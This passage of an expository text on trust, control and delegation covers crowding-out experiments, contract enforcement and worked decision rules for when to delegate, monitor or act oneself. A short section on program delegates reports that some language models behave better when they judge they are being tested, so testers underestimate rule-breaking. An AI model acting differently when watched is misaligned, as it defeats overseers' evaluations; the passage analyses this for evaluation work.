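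The effect of supervision may also depend on who supervises. Harry Barkema (1995) found that managers of Dutch firms worked longer hours when a parent company supervised them more closely, but shorter hours when their own chief executive, whom they knew personally, did so. This was not an experiment, so the chief executives may have been closely supervising managers who were already working less. However, David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval found a similar pattern in a 2008 laboratory experiment. Most delegates worked harder when the delegator monitored them more, but there was some evidence that effort fell once monitoring passed a certain level, and the personal link between the two people contributed to the fall.

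### Enforcement that is neither weak nor strong

Control can also reduce trustworthiness in ways other than hurting people's feelings. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, considered contracts in which one party has to commit itself before knowing whether the other will perform. If the other breaks the contract, a court may or may not put things right. They argue that people keep their contracts when the probability of enforcement is high or low, but break them when it is in between.

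A simplified example shows how this can happen. An organiser decides whether to hire a travel agent. If the organiser doesn't, the organiser and the agent each get 10. If the organiser hires the agent and the agent performs, each gets 40. If the agent takes the money and does nothing, a court enforces the contract with probability p. If the court enforces it, the organiser gets 40 and the agent gets 10. Otherwise, the organiser gets nothing and the agent gets 60.

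A selfish agent will cheat if 60(1 − p) + 10p is more than 40, which is true when p is below 0.4. An organiser who is *certain* that the agent will cheat should still hire if 40p is more than 10, which is true when p is above 0.25. There are thus three ranges:

| Probability of enforcement | What the organiser does | Who does better, an honest agent or a cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Hires only agents who seem honest | The honest agent, if organisers can tell them apart well enough |
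| Between 0.25 and 0.4 | Hires anybody, since the court offers enough protection | The cheat |
| Above 0.4 | Hires anybody | The honest agent, since cheating no longer pays |

At p = 0.3, for instance, an honest agent earns 40 per job and a cheat earns 45 on average. At p = 0.1, a cheat earns 55 per job but may get few jobs. If organisers hire honest agents 90 per cent of the time and cheats 40 per cent of the time, honest agents average 37 and cheats 28.

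Bohnet and colleagues add that people's preferences adapt over time towards whatever does well. They predict that weak enforcement will therefore increase, or "crowd in", trustworthiness, while a medium level will reduce it. In a laboratory test, groups played a contract game under different probabilities of enforcement, and the results supported the prediction.

The cheats in this story prosper because the court has removed the organiser's reason to find out whom to hire. They don't resent the court. The trouble starts on the delegator's side, which the experiments on hidden costs mostly leave out. A refundable ticket similarly makes it less important for an organiser to choose a good secretary, and if every organiser in town holds one, careful secretaries gain nothing from their care. The argument depends on organisers being able to judge honesty to some degree. If they can't, cheats do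 just as well under weak enforcement, until organisers stop hiring.

### Contracts and trust between firms

Firms cannot easily take part in such experiments, so most evidence about firms comes from surveys. Many management scholars used to think a detailed contract signals distrust and so encourages the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested this on firms that bought information services from other firms. They compared how detailed and customised the contracts were with how far buyer and supplier relied on trust, cooperation and open exchange of information.

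Poppo and Zenger found that managers who wrote more customised contracts also reported more trust and cooperation, and that exchanges combining such contracts with trust performed better. They concluded that contracts and trust are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful.

Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 studies covering about 33,000 relationships between organisations. Contracts, trust and shared norms again tended to occur together, and were jointly associated with better performance and less opportunism. The strength of the link varied with the country's institutions, the type and length of the relationship, and how the researchers had measured contracts and trust. These findings make it hard to maintain that a detailed contract normally drives out trust.

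It doesn't follow that contracts *produce* trust, or the reverse. Suppose firms make equal numbers of large and small deals, and that 80 per cent of the large deals have a detailed contract but only 20 per cent of the small ones do. Large deals also bring many meetings, which build trust. Suppose finally that a detailed contract reduces the proportion of trusting partners by ten percentage points in deals of either size:

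| | Detailed contract | No detailed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Large deals with high trust | 78% | 88% |
| Small deals with high trust | 13% | 23% |
| All deals with high trust | 65% | 36% |

The contract harms trust in every deal, but a survey that ignored size would show trust nearly twice as common among firms with detailed contracts. Researchers usually adjust for size, but they can't adjust for everything that makes two firms both careful and friendly.

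The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Firms that already trust each other may be more willing to spend three months negotiating details. Partnerships in which a harsh contract destroyed trust may have ended before the survey. And if one manager answers all the questions, being pleased with the partner may lead them to describe both the contract and the relationship generously.

Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) studied contracts between firms that had fallen into a dispute. Control clauses, such as penalties and audit rights, were associated with more trust in the partner's competence but less in its goodwill, and on balance with a lower chance that the firms would keep working together. Coordination clauses, such as those setting out who reports what to whom, were associated with more trust in competence and a higher chance of continuing. A survey that measures contracts by page count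 does not distinguish between these two kinds of clause.

In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of causation by varying both trust and enforcement in a laboratory experiment. By trust they mean the belief that other people are trustworthy, which is close to strict trust. More trust did not increase the gains from trade when opportunities for enforcement were poor, but it increased them greatly when those opportunities were richer.

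This is surprising if control is a substitute for trust, because trust should then matter most where control is weak. Bartling and colleagues explain the result by the number of stable patterns of behaviour the two parties can settle into. Suppose an organiser can offer a travel agent good pay and the prospect of repeat work, and can drop the agent after a bad job. If the organiser expects the agent to respond well, the organiser makes the offer, the agent has something to lose, and both do well. If the organiser expects the agent to cheat anyway, the organiser never makes the offer and never learns that it would have worked. Which outcome occurs depends on trust. Without these means of reward and punishment, a trusting organiser loses money to agents who would take advantage of anyone.

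So control and trust can be complements even when control makes nobody more trustworthy. The organiser needs some control to make trusting safe enough to try, and some trust to be willing to try. The laboratory results show that the kind of complementarity Poppo and Zenger described can be causal, but not how often real firms are in the organiser's position.

### When control helps and when it harms

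What the delegate infers from a control explains much of the disagreement. If the conference treasurer asks everyone who spends its money for receipts, the secretary learns nothing about what anyone thinks of her, but she learns a good deal if he asks only her. A control that the organisers also accept for themselves, or that she helped to design, is also hard to read as an insult. The experiments on exogenous, two-sided and agreed minimums all support this. Explaining the control may help too, but only if the explanation is believable, and a delegator who distrusts the delegate will have trouble finding one.

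Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold (2016) had some participants play a coordination game together before they played a version of Kosfeld and Falk's game, while others worked alone. Delegates who had played together gave more effort, but control also reduced their effort more. Delegates with no shared history had less goodwill to lose. Barkema's managers and the difference between internet and laboratory experiments fit the same pattern. The callers who felt well treated were also the least likely to need watching, so control tends to do the least good and the most harm where the relationship is already good.

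A relationship can also make control easier to accept. During the first pandemic lockdown, Schmelz (2021) asked nearly 4,800 people in Germany whether they would support various measures if these were voluntary, and whether they would if the state enforced them. Many supported a measure less if it was compulsory, but this was less common among people who trusted the information the government gave them. The friendly delegate in the laboratory sees a check as a change in the relationship, while a citizen who trusts the government may assume it has a reason for enforcing a measure. A delegate who trusts a delegator who has always checked probably reacts more like that citizen.

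In the same survey, opposition to compulsion was rare for masks but frequent for vaccination and for a contact-tracing app. People seem to resent control more when it affects their bodies or private information than when it concerns what they do in a shop. Similarly, a secretary might readily accept a limit on fares but object if the organiser asked to read her email.

Finally, control works better on tasks whose important parts the delegator can see. An organiser can easily check the fare and date of a train ticket, so a secretary who cares only about looking good will get them right. It is much harder to check whether she thought to ask if the speaker uses a wheelchair. If the checks lead her to concentrate on fares and dates, the organiser may get a cheaper ticket for the correct day on a train the speaker can't board. When a task depends on such unprompted care, the harm from even a small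 loss of goodwill may outweigh the benefit of checking.

### Delegates that are programs

In their 2002 article on trust and control, Falcone and Castelfranchi set this problem aside for artificial delegates, for the moment, because they expected the psychology of such agents to be too simple for it to arise. That was reasonable for a booking script, which runs the same way whether or not anybody reads its log.

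Language-model agents no longer fit this description. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some models behave differently when they judge that somebody is testing them. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that a task looks artificial, then follow the rules more closely than it does on similar tasks it takes to be real.

These models resemble the rational cheaters in the call centres more than the delegates in Kosfeld and Falk's game. Those delegates gave less because a delegator had chosen to control them, whereas the models behave better when they detect signs of observation. This could happen without resentment or fear, because training may have rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, so that the models learned to connect the two.

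A delegator can badly underestimate how often a model breaks rules if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the jobs it classifies as tests and in 4 per cent of the others. If it correctly identifies 70 per cent of tests, a tester will measure a rate of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9 per cent. If it mistakes only 10 per cent of real jobs for tests, the rate in use is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 3.7 per cent. The real rate is nearly twice the measured one, even though the tester counted correctly.

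Testers can check a model covertly by giving it a test that it cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Such tests are harder to build for models that are better at detecting small inconsistencies, such as an airline with only one flight or a customer whose emails all arrive at the same second. But testers can also run the same job with and without the signs of a test and measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

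## When is it better to do the task, delegate it, or delegate and monitor?

An organiser who needs to bring a speaker to town can book the trip, leave it to the secretary, or have her book it and then check the booking. It makes sense to compare all three options at once, because a secretary who is too unreliable to leave alone may still be worth using with a check, and checking may take so much time that the organiser would do better to book the trip personally.

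### Castelfranchi and Falcone's decision rule

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, proposed the degree of trust as the basis for a rational decision on whether to delegate. Two years later they put the rule in words: the delegator should rely on the delegate when the risk it accepts in case of failure is smaller than the benefit it can expect in case of success. If p is the degree of trust, S the value of success and F the loss from failure, that means

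p × S > (1 − p) × F

This only compares delegating with doing nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the full rule must also count the alternatives, which include other delegates and the delegator's own action. One way to write it is to work out, for every option,

value = p × S − (1 − p) × F − cost

and choose the highest. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), on networks of devices that delegate tasks to one another, uses the same quantities: a gain, a damage, and a cost that the delegator pays whether or not the delegate succeeds.

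When the delegator considers doing the task itself, p is its trust in itself. The product formula for trust has no factor for the belief about dependence, which enters here through the comparison between delegating the task and doing it oneself.

### Three options compared

Suppose that the speaker's arrival is worth 100 to the organiser and her absence costs 50, on a scale that also measures time and money. The organiser can book the trip at a cost of 40 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Asking the secretary costs 5, and she succeeds with probability p. Monitoring her costs another 12 and catches 80 per cent of her failures in time, and the organiser can then repair each of those for 40. The three options are worth:

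- Doing it oneself: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 − 40 = 52.5
- Delegating: 100p − 50(1 − p) − 5 = 150p − 55
- Delegating and monitoring: 100p + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50) − 17 = 62p + 21

The 60 in the last line is the value of a success less the cost of the repair.

| Secretary's chance of success | Do it oneself | Delegate | Delegate and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **52.5** | 5.0 | 45.8 |
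| 0.684 (the original degree of trust) | 52.5 | 47.6 | **63.4** |
| 0.8 | 52.5 | 65.0 | **70.6** |
| 0.95 | 52.5 | **87.5** | 79.9 |

The organiser should make the booking personally if p is below about 0.51, delegate it to the secretary and monitor her if p is between 0.51 and 0.86, and delegate it without monitoring if p is higher.

If monitoring were impossible, the organiser would make the booking personally when p is below about 0.72 and delegate it when p is higher. Monitoring therefore gives the secretary less freedom when p is between 0.72 and 0.86, because the organiser would otherwise have delegated without it. When p is between 0.51 and 0.72, the secretary gets the job only because the organiser can monitor her.

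Compared with leaving the secretary alone, a check pays for itself when

(1 − p) × d × (S + F − R) > M

where d is the proportion of failures it catches, R the cost of a repair and M the cost of monitoring. In the example, each repair turns a loss of 50 into a gain of 60, an improvement of 110, and the check catches 80 per cent of failures, so it saves 88 for every failure. At a cost of 12, it is worth having if the secretary fails more than 13.6 per cent of the time.

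The cost of the check therefore affects what we can infer when an organiser skips it. An organiser who skips a check that would cost 6 must think that the secretary succeeds at least 93 per cent of the time. If the check would cost 20, an estimate of 77 per cent is enough. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, develop a mathematical theory that also relates levels of trust to the costs of monitoring.

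The calculation so far assumes that monitoring doesn't affect how well the secretary works. If it lowers her chance of success by 0.1, monitored delegation is worth 62p + 14.8, and the range of p in which monitoring is best shrinks to between 0.61 and 0.79. The resentful secretary in the earlier example had a larger drop, from 0.684 to 0.513, which makes delegating to her with monitoring worth 52.8, almost exactly as much as booking the trip oneself. If monitoring lowered the secretary's chance by more than about 0.21, the organiser should never monitor. But *Trust and control* argues that control can also make a delegate more reliable. If monitoring raises her chance by 0.1, it is best when p is between 0.41 and 0.92.

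### How much to find out first

The organiser has to estimate p and may get it wrong. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, overconfident delegators choose unreliable delegates, check them too little, and give them choices they cannot handle. Delegators with too little confidence miss good partners, waste time on checks that cause conflicts, and write so many rules that the delegate cannot use its own knowledge.

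In the example, overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. An organiser who believes that p is 0.9 when it is really 0.6 will leave the secretary alone and get 35 on average, when monitoring would have brought 58.2. One who believes that p is 0.6 when it is really 0.9 will monitor her unnecessarily and get 76.8 instead of 80. Near a boundary, a wrong choice makes little difference. At a p of 0.84, the organiser should monitor, but leaving her alone lowers the average by only about 2.

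A delegator can also collect too much evidence about a delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that it should stop when the resources needed to collect more would outweigh the benefit to the decision. They consider a delegator that continues past this point too prudent, although it may seem to trust too much because it ends up with more trust than it needs.

Suppose that the organiser has never worked with the secretary and thinks she is equally likely to be good (p = 0.9) or poor (p = 0.5). A former colleague of hers could tell the organiser which. The organiser would then leave her alone if she is good and get 80, or make the booking if she is poor and get 52.5, for an average of 66.25. Without the colleague's help, the best choice is to monitor her, which is worth 64.4, so ringing the colleague adds less than 2. If monitoring were impossible, the call would add almost 14, because the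 organiser would otherwise have to make the booking or leave it to her unchecked. A delegator who can check the work has much less reason to investigate the worker, at least for a single task.

Waiting to act can also do harm. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a team game in which language-model agents paid coins to verify information and kept the rest if the team escaped and they survived. Most deaths came from a penalty applied when no agent volunteered, and weaker models died this way more often. GPT-5.1, which verified least among the models that adjusted their trust to events, also committed itself most often and kept the coins it had not spent. The game was designed to penalize hesitation, so the result does not mean that checking is usually wasteful.

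### A limit on acceptable damage

Choosing the option with the highest average value can expose the delegator to a loss they could not bear. Suppose that the speaker's absence costs 500 instead of 50, because a sponsor would withdraw, and that the secretary succeeds 98 per cent of the time. On average, leaving her alone is then worth 83, monitoring her is worth 80, and the organiser making the booking is worth 30. An organiser who goes by the average would leave her alone and accept a 2 per cent chance of losing 500.

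Castelfranchi and Falcone add an "acceptable damage" threshold to their model, so that a delegator can reject an option because the possible damage is too great, however unlikely it is and however large the payoff. They expect the threshold to differ between agents, and think a good artificial decision maker would also benefit from having one. Two organisers with identical estimates can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

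Economists usually handle this kind of caution by giving large losses extra weight, so a large enough payoff can always make up for the danger. Under Castelfranchi and Falcone's threshold, no payoff can make up for too much danger, which seems right for an organiser who would go bankrupt.

The threshold is hard to apply literally, though. Monitoring only reduces the chance of losing 500 from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so an organiser who will not risk 500 at any probability has to reject monitoring too. The organiser also has to reject making the booking personally, which fails 5 per cent of the time, and cancelling the talk may lose the sponsor anyway. Almost any task has some conceivable outcome that the delegator could not accept. The threshold seems to need a probability below which the delegator ignores the damage, which makes it somewhat more like an average.

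It works better as a guide to choosing safeguards. Suppose that for 10 the organiser can buy insurance that reduces the loss from 500 to 100. Delegating with insurance is worth 200p − 115, or 81 when p is 0.98. Insurance therefore costs the organiser 2 on average and reduces the worst-case loss from 505 to 115. Monitoring costs slightly more on average and doesn't improve the worst case. An organiser mainly concerned with the size of the loss should therefore look first for a way to cap it, such as a refundable ticket or a spending limit on a card.

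### What moves the boundaries

The same method shows how the choice changes with the task. In each row below, everything else is as in the original example.

| Change | Do it oneself | Delegate and monitor | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p below 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| A failure costs 500 | below 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| The check catches half of failures | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
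| Nobody can repair a failure | below 0.72 | never | above 0.72 |
| The organiser cannot book, but a travel agent will for 60 | below 0.45 (the agent does it) | 0.45 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |

**Dependence.** The last row assumes that the travel agent never fails and can also repair the secretary's mistakes, again for 60. The agent replaces the organiser's own effort but is worth only 40, so the organiser should use the secretary at lower levels of trust than before. If there is no travel agent either, the organiser must choose between the secretary and no speaker. Monitoring can't help, because nobody could act on what it revealed. If having no speaker is worth 0, perhaps because the organiser has not announced the talk, delegating makes sense when p is above 0.37. If having no speaker is a loss of the full 50, delegating makes sense when p is above 0.03. A delegator in that position may rely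 on someone it hardly trusts, which an observer can mistake for confidence.

**Irreversible harm.** Failure often does more harm when a task can't be undone, which widens the range in which monitoring is best. But irreversibility also makes a late check useless, which puts the organiser in the fourth row, where monitoring is never worthwhile. Which effect is stronger depends on when the check happens. A check just before the ticket purchase belongs in the second row, and a check of the receipt belongs in the fourth. People seem to feel this difference, since the 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) most wanted to approve a software agent's work when it was handling email, where they could not take back a mistake.

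Monitoring is less useful when results are hard to check. An organiser can easily see whether a ticket has the right date, but may not notice that the connection is too tight for a speaker who walks slowly. If the check catches only half of the failures, the middle band, where it is best to delegate and monitor, is just 0.10 wide. The band disappears if the check catches less than about 39 per cent of failures, or if it is thorough but costs more than about 25. The organiser then has to make the booking personally or find a delegate who can be trusted without a check.

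The example slightly overstates the benefit of monitoring, because it assumes that repairs always work even though the organiser's own bookings fail one time in twenty. If one repair in twenty also fails, monitoring is best between 0.55 and 0.85.

### Paying for effort

So far, p has been a fixed property of the delegate, apart from its reaction to being checked. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the delegate choose between high and low effort, and let the delegator influence that choice. The delegator has five options:

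- Simple delegation: it pays a fixed amount and ignores effort.
- Delegation without monitoring: it makes the payment depend on the outcome.
- Delegation with monitoring: it pays to observe the delegate's effort, and makes the payment depend on that.
- Delegation with a reputational incentive: it also counts what the delegate would gain or lose in reputation.
- Abstaining, which can mean falling back on a less risky task.

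The delegator works out the cheapest suitable contract for each candidate and each kind of delegation, then offers the best one. Under an outcome contract, the delegate must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing, and at least as well with the effort the delegator wants as with any other level of effort.

In their simulation, a success is worth 12 to the delegator and a failure costs it 1. High effort costs the delegate 2, low effort costs 1, and refusing the task is worth 1. One type of delegate succeeds about 75 per cent of the time with high effort and 25 per cent with low effort. A fixed payment of 3 covers high effort, but the delegate keeps more of it by making a low effort. The delegator then loses 0.75 on average and would do better not to delegate. If it instead pays 3.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure, the delegate receives an average of 3 with high effort and 2 with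 low effort. The extra pay just covers the extra effort, so a tiny additional bonus for success would make high effort the better choice. With high effort, the delegator still pays about 3 on average but now gains 5.75.

Monitoring costs 2 in the simulation. If the delegator observes the effort and pays 3 for high effort, it gains only 3.75, so an outcome contract appears to be better. But to write that contract, the delegator has to know the figures of 75 and 25 per cent, and it can learn them only by observing effort. Burnett and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a way to gather information for later decisions. They estimate its value by imagining that the delegator sees one more success or failure, and calculating how much this could change, at most, what it expects from its next delegation. Because they use the largest possible change instead of the average, the estimate will often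 be too high.

Reputation can replace part of the payment. In one model, the price a delegate can ask is inversely proportional to its estimated failure rate. Suppose a delegate with a 70 per cent success rate can charge 1 for its time and still compete with its rivals. If a success raised the estimate to 75 per cent, it could charge 1.2, and if a failure lowered it to 65 per cent, only 0.86. Success is therefore already worth 0.34 more to the delegate than failure, so the delegator can reduce the gap between its payments for success and failure from 2 to about 1.66.

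Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 delegators and 500 potential delegates in small groups that broke up after five rounds. Delegators limited to simple delegation, with no incentives, gained 1.8 per interaction on average. Those limited to outcome contracts did worse, gaining about 0, because they had no way to learn how much effort mattered. When they could also monitor, the gain rose to around 2.4, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. The delegators monitored a good deal at first and less as they learned.

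This is evidence that control can make delegation worthwhile when trust is low, but in this model a failure loses one-twelfth of what a success gains, and monitoring doesn't correct mistakes. A delegator facing the sponsor's loss of 500 would care less about learning for next time and more about catching the mistake.

The model can also favour a less trusted delegate. *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing* (2013) notes that Burnett and colleagues take into account that trusted partners may charge more, which makes them a poor choice when a task can do little harm. For example, a travel agent might succeed 95 per cent of the time and charge 25, while the secretary succeeds 68.4 per cent of the time and costs 5. In the original example the agent is worth 67.5, more than the secretary with or without monitoring. If a success is worth only 40 and a failure costs 10, the agent is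 worth 12.5 and the secretary 19.2.

### Intelligent AI Delegation

The three-way example leaves out much that a software agent would have to consider before delegating a task to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, clarifies roles, boundaries and intentions, and includes ways to establish trust. This definition is much narrower than Castelfranchi and Falcone's, and excludes both relying on a secretary who has never heard of the organiser and calling a simple subroutine.

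Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that are relevant to how to delegate it. Most of them correspond to numbers in the example.

| Feature | What it covers | Where it would enter the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of steps and difficulty of the reasoning | The secretary's and the organiser's chances of success |
| Criticality | How bad a failure would be | The loss of 50 |
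| Uncertainty | Doubt about the circumstances, the inputs or the outcome | How far the organiser can rely on its estimate of p |
| Duration | From an instant to weeks | The number and cost of checks |
| Cost | Money or computing spent on the work | The 5 for delegating |
| Resource requirements | Tools, data access, permissions, human skills | Who is able to do the task at all |
| Constraints | Legal, ethical and practical limits | What counts as a success |
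| Verifiability | How hard it is to check the result | The 12 for monitoring and the 80 per cent catch rate |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effects | Whether a repair for 40 is possible |
| Contextuality | How much background the delegate needs, and how sensitive it is | The cost of briefing the secretary, and of a leak |
| Subjectivity | Whether success is a matter of taste | The catch rate, since only the organiser may be able to judge |

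They reach conclusions similar to those in the example about verifiability and reversibility. A delegator can give an agent it has no reason to trust a task whose result it can check automatically, such as a mathematical proof. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision. Irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade, need stricter limits on authority than drafting an email does. They also expect that assurance in critical work will sometimes cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper than an AI one.

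In their account, an AI agent with a task has four options. It can do the task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to another agent it has come to trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. The last three differ in price and in how sure the delegator can be of p. The framework gives no formula for choosing among them, but a delegator that had the estimates could use the decision rule above.

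A delegator's estimate of its own ability may be the least reliable estimate it makes. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator needs to know its own abilities, and that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Suppose an agent in the organiser's position thinks it succeeds 95 per cent of the time but actually succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It values doing the task at 52.5, though the true value is 15. Suppose it could also delegate to an agent with a p of 0.5 and monitor it, for a value of 52. It will do the task itself and end up 37 worse off on average than if it had delegated and monitored. An agent that overestimates everyone, including itself, would make different mistakes, and would probably leave too many delegates unchecked.

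In human organisations, a manager can supervise only so many people, and Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. In the example, a tired organiser watching forty secretaries will catch fewer than 80 per cent of their failures. They also describe an "authority gradient", a gap in experience or rank so wide that a junior does not object to a bad instruction. A language model inclined to please its user may also fail to object. In a long chain, each agent might pass on a slightly misunderstood request because nothing in it breaks an explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should sometimes stop and question a request that is technically permissible but ambiguous.

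The framework is a proposal, which Tomašev and colleagues hope will inform future protocols for networks of agents. They support it with research on organisations and earlier software, but report no trial comparing agents that follow it with agents that don't. Other researchers have tested mechanisms resembling some of its parts. For example, the supervisors that Canale and Soulis placed before irreversible actions rescued many failing jobs, but did not have to decide whether a job was worth delegating or supervising.

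## How should control change as confidence changes?

An organiser who ought to check a secretary's first booking will probably not need to check her fiftieth. In the earlier example, the organiser should make the booking personally if the secretary's chance of success is below 0.51, delegate and monitor between 0.51 and 0.86, and delegate without monitoring above 0.86. Every booking changes the organiser's estimate of that chance, so the control has to change too.

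In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi used the term "adjustable autonomy" for changing an agent's freedom as the situation changes. They deferred the question of how a delegation should respond to results that arrive during the job, and returned to the subject two years later in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*.

### Who adjusts what

In the 2001 article, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that either party can adjust a delegation, and that either can widen or narrow the delegate's freedom. They stress four dimensions of that freedom. In the speaker's case, the changes might look like this:

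| Dimension | A change by the organiser | A change by the secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Openness of the task | Replaces "any direct flight" with "the 14:10" (less freedom) | Books a train because the pilots are on strike (more) |
| Control | Stops approving fares before she pays (more) | Asks the organiser to check the visa rules with her (less) |
| Initiative in reopening negotiations | Invites her to ring whenever she finds a better plan (more) | Treats the request as settled and proposes nothing (less) |
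| Strength of the delegation | Asks for a firm commitment after years of relying on her habit (less) | Withdraws from the agreement but says she will probably book anyway (more) |

These dimensions can move in opposite directions. If the organiser changes the instruction from "book the 14:10 flight" to "book any flight under 600 euros" and starts approving each payment, the secretary has more to decide but less power to act on her decisions. It would be hard to say whether her autonomy has risen or fallen overall, and the organiser doesn't need to know. The check before payment may be what makes it safe to let her choose the flight.

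According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a delegator adjusts the delegate's autonomy because of a "crisis of trust". That phrase fits reductions in autonomy better than increases, which more often follow a run of good results. A delegate adjusts its own autonomy because it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the delegator has.

The right adjustment depends on which belief has changed. If the secretary chose a bad connection, the organiser can name the flight next time. If she chose well but forgot to pay, the organiser can send a reminder on Friday, because naming the flight won't help. If she did everything right and the pilots went on strike, the organiser should probably open the request rather than narrow it, since the secretary is better placed to find another way. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a similar trade-off in their 2000 paper. In their account,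 a delegator can rely on a less trusted delegate in a safe environment, and can reasonably accept a less safe environment with less external monitoring when the delegate is highly trusted.

The secretary's own view of how much control she needs is also evidence. She seldom has a reason to understate her abilities, so an organiser can usually believe her when she asks for help with visas. Her claim that nobody needs to approve her fares is weaker evidence, because a careless secretary might make it too.

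Sometimes each party has to estimate the other's confidence. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) discusses a car that a person drives on the instructions of an artificial agent, which takes over if it recognises danger. To know when to take over, the agent has to judge how far to trust the driver. A skilled driver who distrusts the agent may ignore its instructions, so the agent also has to estimate how much the driver trusts it. It might do better to explain an instruction than to take the wheel.

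### Too much confidence and too little

When people complain of too much trust, they can mean three different things, and Castelfranchi and Falcone count only two of them as overconfidence:

- The delegator has collected more evidence in the delegate's favour than the decision needs. This is excessive caution.
- The delegator thinks better of the delegate than the evidence warrants.
- The delegator judges the delegate correctly but accepts too much risk.

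Centeio Jorge and colleagues call trust appropriate when it matches the delegate's actual trustworthiness, which rules out only the second problem. An organiser who correctly puts the secretary's chance at 0.7 but still leaves her alone has appropriate trust but chooses the wrong level of control, because the booking is worth 50 on average, compared with 64.4 if the organiser monitors her. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also acknowledge that the appropriate level of belief is difficult to define formally and to measure.

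Overconfident delegators also grow careless or distracted in their own work, according to Castelfranchi and Falcone, and repair failures late and at extra expense.

The blog Overcoming Bias quotes the abstract of an economic study which estimated that trusting either too much or too little can cost a person about as much income as not going to college. The researchers attribute this to people expecting others to resemble themselves. Very trustworthy people expect too much of others and are cheated more often, while untrustworthy people avoid being cheated but miss profitable opportunities. Income may also affect trust, since someone with savings can better afford to take a chance on a stranger.

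### Learning how far to rely on someone

Suppose that the organiser knows nothing about a new secretary and considers every value of p, her chance of success, equally likely. After n bookings, of which s succeeded, the organiser's estimate of p should be

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before the first booking, the estimate is 0.5, so monitored delegation is worth 52 and making the booking personally is worth 52.5. The organiser therefore makes the booking. The organiser learns nothing about the secretary this way, so the comparison is the same next time and the organiser makes the same choice, perhaps for years.

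A trial would be worthwhile over two bookings. Delegating the first booking and monitoring it has an expected value of 52, which is 0.5 less than booking personally. If the secretary succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.67 and monitored delegation is worth 62.3 next time. If she fails, the estimate falls to 0.33 and the organiser goes back to booking personally. The trial's expected value over both bookings is 52 + 0.5 × 62.3 + 0.5 × 52.5, or about 109.4, compared with 105 for making both personally.

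Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is that a delegator should stop gathering evidence when the drawbacks of gathering more outweigh the benefits. The rule gives the right answer here only if the organiser considers later bookings as well as the present one. An organiser who expects to use the secretary only once should not run the trial.

The organiser could also try her without a check and see whether the speaker arrives. That gives the same information but costs 32.5 on average. A check therefore rescues some bookings and also reduces the cost of learning about a stranger.

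If the secretary keeps succeeding, the organiser should eventually stop checking:

| Record so far | Estimate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No bookings | 0.50 | One monitored trial, if there will be more bookings |
| 1 success | 0.67 | Monitor |
| 5 successes | 0.857 | Monitor |
| 6 successes | 0.875 | Leave her alone |
| 6 successes, then 1 failure | 0.78 | Monitor |
| The same, then 6 more successes | 0.867 | Leave her alone |

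At a boundary of 0.86, the organiser drops the check only if the expected failure rate is below about one in seven bookings, so one failure cancels the effect of about six successes. Trust is therefore hard to win and easy to lose in this example even without emotion, though people often attribute that pattern to psychology. The effect is stronger when the boundary is higher. If a failure cost 500 instead of 50, the organiser would need 36 successes in a row before dropping the check.

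Six successes do not prove that a secretary is reliable, because one with a p of 0.7 has a 12 per cent chance of producing them. However, exactly when the organiser drops the check matters little, since at an estimate of 0.875 dropping it gains only about 1 per booking. An organiser who feels uneasy can reasonably wait for a few more successes.

Learning corrects overconfidence more readily than excessive caution. In the earlier example, the organiser who puts p at 0.9 when it is really 0.6 loses about 23 per booking by not monitoring. The secretary's first failure comes after two or three more bookings on average, and the average loss up to then is about 58. If the 0.9 rests on eight successes and the failure comes on the third booking, the estimate falls to 0.85 and the organiser starts checking. Another organiser, who estimates p at 0.5 when it is really 0.95, makes every booking personally.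 This costs 35 per booking and produces no evidence that could correct the estimate. After two bookings, the cautious organiser has lost 70, more than the overconfident one loses on average up to the first failure.

Jerker Denrell and James March described this trap in 2001 as the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. The effect gives a delegator a reason to occasionally retry a delegate who did badly at first.

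### When repairs hide mistakes

The table counts a booking as a success only if the secretary got it right without help. An organiser may instead count every conference that went well, including those where the secretary needed help, and after twenty of them it may seem obvious that the secretary can work alone.

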